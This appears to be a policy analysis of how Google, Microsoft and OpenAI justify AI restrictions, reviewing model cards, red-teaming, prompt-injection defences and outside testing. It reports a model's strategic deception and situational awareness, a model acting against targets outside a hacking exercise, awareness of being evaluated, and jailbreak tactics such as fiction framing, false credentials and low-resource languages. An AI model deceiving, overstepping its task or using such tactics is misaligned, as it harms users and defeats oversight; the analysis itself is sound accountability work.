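Google doesn't name the person or body that accepts the risk. It writes in the framework that it has clearly allocated responsibilities throughout the organisation, and in the Gemini 3 Pro report it attributes the launch approval to "internal decision making processes". OpenAI at least names its Safety Advisory Group and states that company leaders make the final decision.

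The framework also doesn't commit Google to publishing assessment results. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with government authorities. Google does publish model cards and some longer reports, but outsiders can't cite the framework to demand them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, notes that this version was the only one Google issued without a press release.

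Safety engineers usually want a named owner for each residual risk and a record of why that person accepted it. For example, under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a worse rating requires a more senior person to accept the remaining risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's acquisition executive can accept a high one. The acceptance goes into a hazard log, along with the measures taken and the evidence that they worked.

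Google may well keep similar records internally. It could publish the reason a risk was accepted and the job title of the person who accepted it without helping attackers.

One passage in the Gemini 3 Pro report comes close to such a record. Outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind acknowledged that users might encounter this when the model works as an agent, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and situational awareness (discovering and using facts about its own deployment). The model solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges.

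Three months later, part of that reasoning had weakened. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better at stealth, but it succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind reports in the model card that Gemini 3.1 Pro was inconsistent on the other challenges and stayed below the alert threshold, but does not revisit the deception finding. With a hazard log, the risk's owner would have had to decide whether the old reason for accepting it still held.

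### Cybersecurity from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

A model reaches Google's critical level for cybersecurity if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". To work out what this means in practice, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage cost the attackers and how much AI could reduce that cost.

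Google's main test for Gemini 3 Pro was a set of 12 hard challenges, each covering a single task such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The model solved 11, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed the alert threshold. But it completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack. Based on that preliminary result, Google concluded that the model was below the critical level.

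Google counted a challenge as solved if any of the model's 75 attempts succeeded. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 75. Generous scoring is the cautious choice when testing whether a model is dangerous. But Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro better tools and longer runs than the older models, so the rise from six to 11 solved challenges isn't due only to the model.

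The model solved none of the 13 newer challenges, but with so few, that result is compatible with an ability to solve about 21% of similar ones. The bigger problem is that the critical level concerns help for human attackers, and a model that completed three of an attack's four stages would score zero even though it could save an attacker most of the work. Google treats partial automation as a route to harm, but it doesn't report how much of each challenge the model completed.

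Google kept its cyber safeguards in place "as a precautionary measure". They include filters on users' requests and refusal training. Gemini 3 Pro should not give concrete help with an attack. It may analyse published vulnerabilities, discuss defensive coding and answer general questions about attacks if the information is easy to find and the user hasn't named a target. The rule is fairly clear, and anyone can test it.

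Google doesn't trace any of these restrictions to a red-team finding. It writes that internal and external red teams continually test the safeguards and that it uses their feedback to improve them, but gives no example of a successful attack or a resulting fix. It also judges that the safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk, but reports no refusal rate or attack success rate. The detailed measurements therefore support the claim that Gemini 3 Pro has some dangerous abilities, but not the claim that the restrictions contain them.

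The 3.1 Pro card has even less on cybersecurity. Google reports that the model's cyber abilities increased and that the model passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level, but it gives no cyber scores. The card's table does include scores for other areas, such as an average of 1.27 on AI research tasks, up from 1.04. The card refers readers to the documents for Gemini 3 Pro, a less capable model, for risks, safeguards and known limitations. Google also reports that Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, didn't make it any better at cyberattacks, which counts against an extra restriction.

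Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold in 2025, and its two successors have passed it too, so readers can no longer use the alert to tell these models apart. To compare them, readers would need to know how far each model is from the critical level, but Google doesn't give a score for that level.

Google can also change an assessment's result by revising its framework. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and at first Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark but stayed below the alert threshold in a revised framework that Google describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. The revision may be an improvement, but it makes the two results hard to compare.

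The documents for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026, are much longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse and resist jailbreaks, topics the earlier report discussed in a few sentences. It also covers monitoring after launch, action against accounts and trusted access.

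Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini 4 lists cyber scores for Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model that followed two weeks later. The page also lists scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical.

| Test | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC-bench Pro | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | 42.0% | 54.8% | 42.4% |
| CWE-bench | 68.0% | 71.0% | 68.0% |

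Carbon beat Astra on all three tests. That doesn't put Carbon at Google's critical level, because the two companies define their levels differently and OpenAI also relied on long trials against real software. But when a model is this capable, outsiders need a more precise definition than "severe scale" to check whether it has reached that level.

### Why defenders got Carbon first

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Carbon on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describing it as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that only cyber defenders could use it at first. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

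Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the page for its trusted access programme, makes a general case for giving defenders a head start because attackers could use the same abilities. Anthropic used the same reasoning for Mythos Preview. Google's programme gives early access to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google DeepMind (2026) had made a similar argument in July for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model trained to find and patch vulnerabilities. It limited that model to governments and trusted partners because of the technology's "dual-use nature".

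This argument depends on evidence that the model is very good at cyber work, but that evidence doesn't have to come from a red-team finding. Google's benchmark scores provide some. They don't show how long defenders' head start should last. Carbon's head start lasted 13 days, and many organisations take longer than that just to install a patch. Carbon was presumably no less capable after 13 days, so the case for opening it to everyone has to rest on the safeguards for general users or on what defenders had fixed in the meantime.

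Limiting access can also change which tests Google must run before a release. Under the framework, Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. Google can therefore restrict access before it has evidence about the model's capabilities, which gives it time to collect that evidence.

### Agents that use a browser or a computer

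In October 2025, Google published a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates a browser. Google's general models can now do this kind of work too. Argon scored 74.7% and Carbon 81.5% on part of OSWorld-2.1, a test of operating a computer. The limits on Google's agents therefore increasingly depend on the safeguards for its general models.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro report lists several layers of defence against prompt injection, including classifiers, training, removal of suspicious links, confirmations and warnings to users. It doesn't specify which actions require a confirmation, how often the model asks for one when it should, or how often attacks succeed. OpenAI published all three for Operator, and Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude in Chrome.

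On the Gemini 4 product page, Google calls Argon its "most resilient model yet" against injections hidden in outside content. The claim compares Argon only with earlier Gemini models and doesn't give the rate at which attacks succeed. A customer deciding whether to give an agent access to an inbox would want to know whether that rate is closer to 1% or 40%.

Google's framework covers only significant and severe harm in its chosen areas, so it doesn't help much with the residual risk of these agents. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that forwards one user's files to a thief. Google leaves such risks to its other safety practices, so the five steps don't apply to the harm that users of a browser agent are most likely to suffer. Google does set release conditions for some risks outside the framework. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to meet launch thresholds for child safety that expert teams had developed,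 although the card doesn't include them. A similar threshold for prompt injection would give customers a standard to ask about.

The six questions give poor results for prompt injection and for the 3.1 Pro card's account of cybersecurity.

| Question | Cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro report | Cybersecurity, Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Prompt injection, Gemini 3 Pro report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the restriction exact? | Mostly, with examples of permitted requests | Only by reference to earlier documents | No, confirmations without a list of actions |
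| Is there a description of the finding? | Yes for the model's abilities, no for red teaming | One general statement | No |
| Are there measurements, with samples and conditions? | Yes for abilities, none for safeguards | None | None |
| Is the residual risk clear? | "Substantially" reduced, without an estimate | No | No |
| Is there a reason for this restriction over others? | Partly, to keep educational and defensive uses | No | No |
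| Can outsiders test it? | Yes for ordinary refusals | Yes for ordinary refusals | Partly, by using an agent |

### When the cards come out

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, despite its promises at a summit in Seoul the year before. The card was still missing on 9 April, a week after a spokesperson first told Fortune that it was coming. Google said it had tested the model before release, so it had results it could have shared while people were already using the model.

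Google then published the documents in stages. In the preview version's card, as updated on 9 May, Google DeepMind put off the technical report until the model's general release. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), was out by July. Linking the report to general release weakens the promise of transparency, because a company can give a model to many people and still call it a preview.

Google has since published model cards faster for its main models. The list on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon to the day Google released each model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) had announced Argon two weeks before its card appeared, but only as "rolling out soon". On the day of Argon's release, Google also published a post about its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The list is less useful for checking older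 models because it gives only the latest date for each card. It now dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card to 27 June 2025, so it no longer shows when the first card appeared or how late it was.

On 23 November, 13 days after Carbon's general release, the list had no separate card for it. Google may consider Carbon a version of Argon, since the framework treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. The framework requires a new capability assessment for a version only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Carbon's lead of almost 13 points over Argon on ExploitGym suggests that it meets the first condition. Outsiders can check Google's judgement on the second only if Google publishes its reasons.

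## Microsoft's transparency notes and application cards

Google's model cards describe models that Google built, but Microsoft's Copilot assistants run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers as well as Microsoft's own. So when a Copilot user runs into a limit, the supplier may have trained the model to refuse, Microsoft may have added a filter or turned off a feature, or the customer's IT department may have changed a setting.

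This makes the reasons for a limit hard to trace. If Copilot declines to write some code, the evidence behind the refusal could be in an OpenAI system card, in Microsoft's internal tests or in an employer's policy. A supplier's test results also don't establish how Copilot behaves, because Microsoft adds its own instructions, filters and data to the model.

### The documents for the two Copilots

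Microsoft publishes a transparency note for people who use Copilot with a personal account. The latest version is dated 18 August 2026. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Outlook, also had a transparency note until Microsoft replaced it with an application card on 17 February 2026.

| | Consumer Copilot note | Microsoft 365 Copilot card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | From Microsoft, OpenAI and others, without versions | OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
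| Main restrictions | Filters on prompts and answers, approval of sensitive actions, no counselling, suspension for serious or repeated violations | Filters, access only to data the user can already open, administrators' limits on the computer-using agent |
| Stated limitations | Stereotypes, invented facts, best performance in English, agents that hidden instructions can deceive | Bias, invented content, a limited set of languages, unsuitable for diagnosing patients or prescribing drugs |
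| Red teaming | Models with and without safeguards, then the whole product before release | One mention, as a way of identifying risks |
| Test results | None | None |
| Failed or successful attacks | None | None |
| Reasons for limits | Mostly general risks | Mostly general risks |

The most specific restriction in the consumer note concerns suicide and self-harm. When a classifier detects signs that a user may be at risk, Copilot ends the conversation and offers crisis resources such as a helpline. Microsoft explains that Copilot's role is limited to detection and referral. It doesn't report how often the classifier misses someone who is at risk, or how often Copilot cuts off someone who isn't, such as a person writing a novel or worrying about a friend.

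In the application card, Microsoft lists nine risks it tested for, including direct jailbreaks and indirect ones (prompt injections). It ran the tests with the safeguards in place, so the results would help readers judge residual risk. But Microsoft only describes what good and bad results would look like and doesn't report which it got.

The card does include more information about the suppliers than the note it replaced. In a December 2025 version of that note, Microsoft named only OpenAI's models. The card also names Anthropic's and refers readers to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which contains measurements of the model, though outside Copilot. Users of the consumer version can't look up the matching system cards, because Microsoft doesn't tell them which model versions it uses.

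Some of the limits in the application card are optional. Administrators can turn the computer-using agent off or restrict the sites it visits, and Microsoft recommends that they use these controls. The product may therefore be quite different from one company to another, even though the same card covers it.

### The Bing chat limits of 2023

Microsoft gave a much more specific reason for a limit in the first weeks of its new Bing chatbot. The chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, opened to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Users soon published long conversations in which it insulted people or, in one case, declared its love for a New York Times reporter.

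On 15 February Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. Two days later Microsoft capped use at five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and said that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. On 21 February it raised the caps to six turns per conversation and 60 per day.

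Any user could test this restriction, and Microsoft described both the problem and the cap's drawbacks for users. It didn't explain why it chose five turns when the problem seemed to start at around 15. The evidence also came from customers after launch, so readers can infer little from it about what Microsoft's testing had found beforehand.

### Case studies in the Transparency Report

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) covers the whole company. It reports that Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 450 cases went through the Sensitive Uses programme, which handles systems that could, for example, injure people or affect their legal status. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. These figures measure effort, and readers would learn more from the number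 of reviews that ended in a restriction, a delay or a cancelled launch.

The case studies are more useful, and one about the image generator MAI-Image-1 has the clearest link between a finding and a restriction. Testers noticed that the model could draw children unprompted, for instance when given "people jumping on a trampoline". The team adjusted its safety system's sensitivity threshold to block more images. Microsoft acknowledges that this also blocked some harmless ones, but considers the tradeoff justified because the risk concerns children. It doesn't say how often the system wrongly allowed or wrongly blocked images, before or after the change.

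For the next version, MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Microsoft kept the existing safeguards because of this result. It did not give an exact count, which would have let readers calculate a rate.

Microsoft's Copilot Health answers questions using people's medical records and wearable data. In May 2026, Microsoft opened it only to selected US users aged 18 and older. Microsoft's reason, an unusual one, was that these users matched the people it studied before release. Limiting a product this way is sensible when a company so far has evidence about only one group.

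The case study on Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, is vaguer. Microsoft tested Cowork against jailbreaks and prompt injections and reports "a higher degree of resistance", without saying higher than what. Cowork must get the user's approval before any action that sends or changes content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Someone who tells Cowork to deal with all of today's email may therefore have approved messages they would have stopped if they had seen them. In the consumer note, Microsoft tells users that they review and approve sensitive actions, but doesn't mention the exception.

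### How Microsoft decides on a release

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, covers five severe risks from the company's most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft has set capability thresholds for the first three and is still researching how to assess the last two.

Microsoft first benchmarks a model's general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering. If the model does well enough to count as a frontier model, staff assess dangerous abilities directly and rate each one low, medium, high or critical. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft must add further safeguards and rate it again. It can release the model only if the new ratings are low or medium, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it can't lower them that far.

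The second rating makes the quality of the safeguards especially important. Microsoft can lower a model's rating if the model reliably refuses to help, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusals would also undermine the rating. OpenAI, by contrast, continues to call a model High or Critical after adding safeguards.

Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. They receive both sets of ratings and a written case that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. Microsoft promises to publish the model's risk classification and information about the relevant tests, a firmer commitment than Google makes in its framework.

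The framework rarely applies to the models from other companies that Copilot uses. Microsoft runs the first check on another developer's model if it has fine-tuned that model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, so the published assessment of severe risks for a GPT or Claude model in Copilot is usually the supplier's.

### MAI-Thinking-1

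Microsoft is the provider of MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model made by its Microsoft AI division and announced in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* is nearly empty. It refers readers to a technical paper for safety results, and under "Acceptable use policy" it has the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information".

Microsoft AI's paper *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has far more about red teaming than either Copilot document. Internal testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios in 15 rounds, with five to ten exchanges per scenario so that they could keep going after a first refusal. They succeeded most often with a few recurring tactics, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction, claiming a professional credential, or repeatedly asking the model to expand a cautious answer.

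Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside firms found further weaknesses. The model was vulnerable to an automated attack that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, and it gave answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft AI responded by training the model on examples of both problems, not by limiting what customers can do with it. It reports large improvements but acknowledges that less common languages still need work.

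Microsoft AI reports that attack success in its priority categories fell by about 22% overall between the version without the fixes and the final candidate. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 50% to 39% or from 5% to 3.9%. By category, attack success fell by about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health. For the overall fall to be only 22%, either mental health attacks made up at least four-fifths of the total or Microsoft AI left out categories that improved less.

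A separate test with about 9,500 jailbreak prompts does have absolute rates. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Type of jailbreak | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One simple change to the prompt | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

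MAI-Thinking-1 did about as well as its rivals, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The rivals' results also reflect their developers' filters, so this isn't strictly a comparison of models. Still, the Copilot documents lack results of this kind.

The tests also left out some important risks. Microsoft AI excluded tool use from its internal red teaming, although it advertises the model for coding tasks that involve editing files and running tests. It also excluded structured tests of dangerous capabilities from this release.

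Microsoft first offered the model to selected customers in a private preview, then opened a public preview in August. In the Transparency Report, Microsoft calls this part of a responsible release process, but it doesn't connect the private preview to any of the weaknesses reported in the paper or name a result that allowed it to widen access.

### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Microsoft set a stricter limit on MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model released on 27 July 2026 for finding and fixing flaws in software. Only customers that Microsoft has selected and approved can use it, and only inside MDASH, Microsoft's system of more than 100 security agents. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) justifies the limit by citing the "dual-use nature" of cyber capabilities, as Anthropic and Google do for their restricted cyber models.

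The model's scores only modestly support this restriction. The model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits on which GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Microsoft AI tested the release version, which had already undergone safety training, so some failures may have been refusals. OpenAI avoids this ambiguity by testing a version that almost never refuses.

MDASH is much more capable than the small model. With the new model handling most of the tasks, it scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a test of finding real vulnerabilities. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, explain that the system passes the hardest tenth of its tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the result is a better reason to restrict MDASH than to restrict the small model. The score also depends on a generous rule that counts any crash as a success. In a clarification on 13 August,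 Suleyman and Gallot reported 90.4% when at least one attempt had to trigger the known flaw, and 86.3% when the system had to choose a single answer.

Microsoft AI published few results from its extensive red teaming. An automated attacker drew on more than one million jailbreak conversations, but Microsoft AI gives no attack success rate. It writes that an unnamed independent third party found no problems of "critical" severity, which leaves open how many problems were one level less severe.

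Microsoft AI is more open about the downside of its caution. It warns that the model may refuse legitimate defensive work when a request is ambiguous, and explains that it chose this cautious setting because it had never released a cyber model before. It may relax the setting as it learns more. The reason is clear, but customers would also want to know how often the model refuses their requests.

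Neither model card gives a rating on the framework's scale from low to critical, possibly because the framework didn't apply to these models. Microsoft uses it mainly for models that fall under laws on frontier AI. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text), pre-training MAI-Thinking-1 took about 7 × 10²⁴, and later training would bring the total closer to the threshold. Microsoft could resolve the uncertainty by stating in the card whether the framework applied.

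### The browsing agent in Edge

Microsoft best explains the limits it sets for an agent that acts in its Edge browser. *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), which accompanied an experimental preview called Actions in Edge, presents prompt injection as the main danger. It notes that researchers, including Microsoft's security teams, had already published attacks that took control of early browsing agents. These attacks could steal data or carry out transactions without the user's consent.

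By default, the agent could visit only sites Microsoft had chosen. Users could approve others, or switch to a strict mode and approve every site. Microsoft also prevented the agent from using saved passwords, downloading files, opening other programs, changing browser settings or granting a site access to the camera. Microsoft reasoned that a hijacked agent can do less damage if it can't reach sensitive data or take dangerous actions. These limits work even when a prompt injection fools the model, as does turning off memory, which OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent.

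Other safeguards depended on detection. A second model paused the agent when a site seemed unrelated to the task, and the agent asked for permission on sensitive sites such as banks. Microsoft was also testing "spotlighting", which marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and promised to report how well it worked. The Transparency Report's summary of Microsoft's defences lists spotlighting but gives no attack success rate with or without it.

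In 2026 Microsoft began offering a similar feature, Browse with Copilot, to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. On its help page, Microsoft gives the example of a recipe page with hidden text that sends the agent to another site to collect sensitive information. The agent asks for the user's attention before it buys something, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. Microsoft describes lists of blocked sites, including adult and gambling sites, but doesn't mention a default list of approved ones. If Microsoft dropped the approved list, the protection is weaker, because a blocklist can't include a malicious page that nobody has found yet.

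Microsoft advises people not to use the feature for banking, but the agent can still work on banking sites while the user watches or takes control. Anthropic blocked financial sites in its Chrome pilot. Microsoft lets companies' IT departments decide when to turn on agentic browsing in Edge for Business.

### The six questions and the value of a product note

| Question | Copilot note and card | MAI-Thinking-1 paper | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card | Edge agent pages |
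| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the restriction exact? | Partly, clearest for self-harm | No particular product limit | Yes for access, less so for refusals | Yes for disabled actions, partly for sites |
| Is there a description of the finding? | No | Yes, by type of attack | No | Published attacks on early agents, in general terms |
| Are there measurements, with samples and conditions? | No | Yes for jailbreaks, only relative changes for red teaming | For abilities, not for safeguards | No |
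| Is the residual risk clear? | General warnings | Jailbreak rates and weak languages | No critical findings | Specific warnings, without rates |
| Is there a reason for this restriction over others? | Rarely | No | Dual use, and caution with a first cyber model | Yes, to limit the damage from a hijacked agent |
| Can outsiders test it? | Yes for ordinary refusals | Yes, with access to the model | Only approved customers | Yes for most limits |

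The Copilot and Edge pages are weak on measurement, but they answer practical questions that launch cards often leave unanswered. On the help page, Microsoft tells subscribers that Browse with Copilot can't read saved passwords but can use cookies. The agent is therefore already signed in wherever the user is signed in, and an attacker who hijacked it might send email from the user's account without learning the password. Microsoft tells users they can prevent this by deleting their cookies or starting with a new browser profile. It also explains that the agent takes screenshots of the pages it works on, and that Microsoft keeps them for up to 30 days unless the user deletes the conversation sooner.

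## Outside testers and legal duties to report

Subscribers can see whether Browse with Copilot pauses before a purchase, but they can't measure how often a hidden instruction gets past its defences. They need those figures from Microsoft, or from an outside body with enough time and access to test the defences properly.

Developers often commission outside tests before a launch and summarise the results in system cards. A test's value to the public depends on who chose the tester, what the tester could see, whether it tested the version customers received, and who wrote the published account. Brundage and colleagues observe that when a test involves non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

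### SecureBio and Astra's biology refusals

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes results from several outside organizations. The results most useful for checking a restriction come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It used its own benchmark, BioTIER, to test whether a version of Astra with safeguards would refuse dangerous biology questions and still answer harmless ones.

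| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused, of the requests SecureBio designated for refusal | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of the benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |

According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the benchmark has 398 requests that a public model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. On the full set, Astra would have answered about 68 of the requests it should have refused, roughly half as many as Sol. It would have refused about seven harmless requests, compared with one or two for Sol. The difference is only about five requests, so chance may explain part of it, but OpenAI also found slightly more over-refusal in Astra in its own test.

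The two organisations' results are further apart on dangerous requests. In OpenAI's test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, even without the filters around the model. SecureBio's lower figure probably reflects different questions and a different view of what the public should be able to ask. For example, 149 of the BioTIER requests concern research that SecureBio would open to vetted scientists but not to everyone, and OpenAI may allow some of these requests. The scoring also differs, since OpenAI counts safe responses while SecureBio counts refusals, including evasive answers.

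Astra didn't refuse 17.1% of requests, but that figure doesn't measure how often it gives away dangerous information, since such answers vary substantially in risk, as SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol. BioTIER also doesn't yet test resistance to jailbreaks, so the results only cover requests made without them.

OpenAI chose to give SecureBio access before the launch and wrote the card's account of the testing. OpenAI doesn't say there whether the version with safeguards matched the one customers received, and it compares Astra only with Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk requests. Astra improved a lot but still fell short of that rate. According to the same report, SecureBio kept control of its methods and tested Sol's refusals after the model's limited release.

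SecureBio's work also confirms one of OpenAI's numbers. Astra scored 55.8% when OpenAI tested its knowledge of virology with 322 questions written by SecureBio. When SecureBio ran its virology test, the model scored 57.8%, excluding questions it refused to answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says one purpose of outside assessments is to confirm a developer's claims. But OpenAI doesn't report that any outside tester has repeated the measurements that matter most for Astra's cyber restrictions, such as the finding that the model completes 2.4% of exploit requests from general users.

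### Four unnamed firms

Four private red-teaming firms searched Astra for jailbreaks, which is the closest thing to an outside test of the cyber restrictions. They used a special connection that showed them which layer of safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI reports that none of the firms found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria.

OpenAI judges a jailbreak's severity by how much forbidden help it unlocks and, if it unlocks any, how much worse it makes the model perform. For cybersecurity, OpenAI measures the loss of performance with ExploitBench, which tests how well a model turns known browser flaws into attacks. Both measures are sensible, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that works on only one request or leaves the model incompetent.

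However, OpenAI doesn't say how much help a jailbreak has to unlock, or how much performance it has to preserve, to count as severe. The firms may have found no jailbreaks, or a dozen that each fell just short of severe. A jailbreak for a single forbidden task might not qualify even if it worked reliably. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of attempts or hours spent, so readers can't put a bound on the true success rate.

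There is reason for caution about the firms' result, because OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations. Its internal attackers could read the model's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, while the outside firms seem to have had less to work with. OpenAI doesn't say whether the firms tested Astra before or after the fixes. Their result is evidence that the fixes worked if they tested afterward, but if they tested earlier, they missed something that insiders found.

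Because OpenAI doesn't name the firms, readers can't look up their record on other models, ask them whether OpenAI's summary is fair, or find out how much of their income comes from OpenAI. OpenAI says it has worked with the testers across several launches, which helps them understand the safeguards but also means they have a regular customer to lose. There may be a good reason for the anonymity, such as a request from the firms, but OpenAI doesn't give one, and it names its other outside testers in the same card.

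### The other tests of Astra

Irregular's tests help explain the reason for the cyber restrictions, but they don't measure how well the restrictions work. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular also published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which readers can compare with the system card's. It leaves out technical details because some of the flaws may still be unpatched.

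The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported the least favorable result. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with no real systems reachable. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that its surroundings were fake, so it might behave better in a real system. Even so, the result is a good reason to have the monitor that can pause Astra's tasks, though OpenAI doesn't connect the two.

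UK AISI and Apollo Research both had little time for testing. UK AISI couldn't finish its tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring while working as an agent, and it made no claim about how well monitors can oversee the model in general. Apollo had three days with a near-final version. It found little misbehaviour but many signs that the model had detected that it was being tested, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence in either direction. OpenAI published these caveats, so readers can see that the testers put little weight on some of the good results.

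### Government tests of ChatGPT agent

UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested ChatGPT agent under voluntary agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the results.

CAISI had early access and later attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. The findings are strong evidence because CAISI tested a real product, but they also mean that customers had been using a version with the flaw. OpenAI published the post in September, about two months after the launch, so people reading the system card in July could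 not have known about the flaw.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's defences against biological misuse in May, before the launch. It had unusually deep access, which included prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, internal policies and the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. OpenAI also turned off account bans during the tests. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded with product fixes, changes to enforcement and more training for its classifiers.

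According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding an attack that worked on many requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, which would probably get a real attacker banned. But OpenAI wrote the account of both institutes' work itself, and it gives no success rates from before and after the fixes. It also doesn't link any of the findings to the limits on the agent's memory or terminal, so it's unclear whether red teamers' discoveries led to those restrictions.

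### Testing products already on sale

SecureBio could compare public models without being hired to do so. It has run BioTIER on 52 models from ten developers, including Google and Anthropic, and published the results itself.

Within three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30%, which SecureBio attributes to new blocks that Google added around the model. The model kept answering harmless questions as before. Claude Opus 4.8 changed very little over the same period, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less often. A steady result like Claude's is some evidence that the developer hasn't quietly relaxed a restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction is strong.

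These shifts are examples of what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. A developer can change filters, tools or instructions without changing the model, and the results of tests on the old settings then no longer apply to the product.

| Test | Who chose the tester | Version | Who wrote the account | Could the tester publish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
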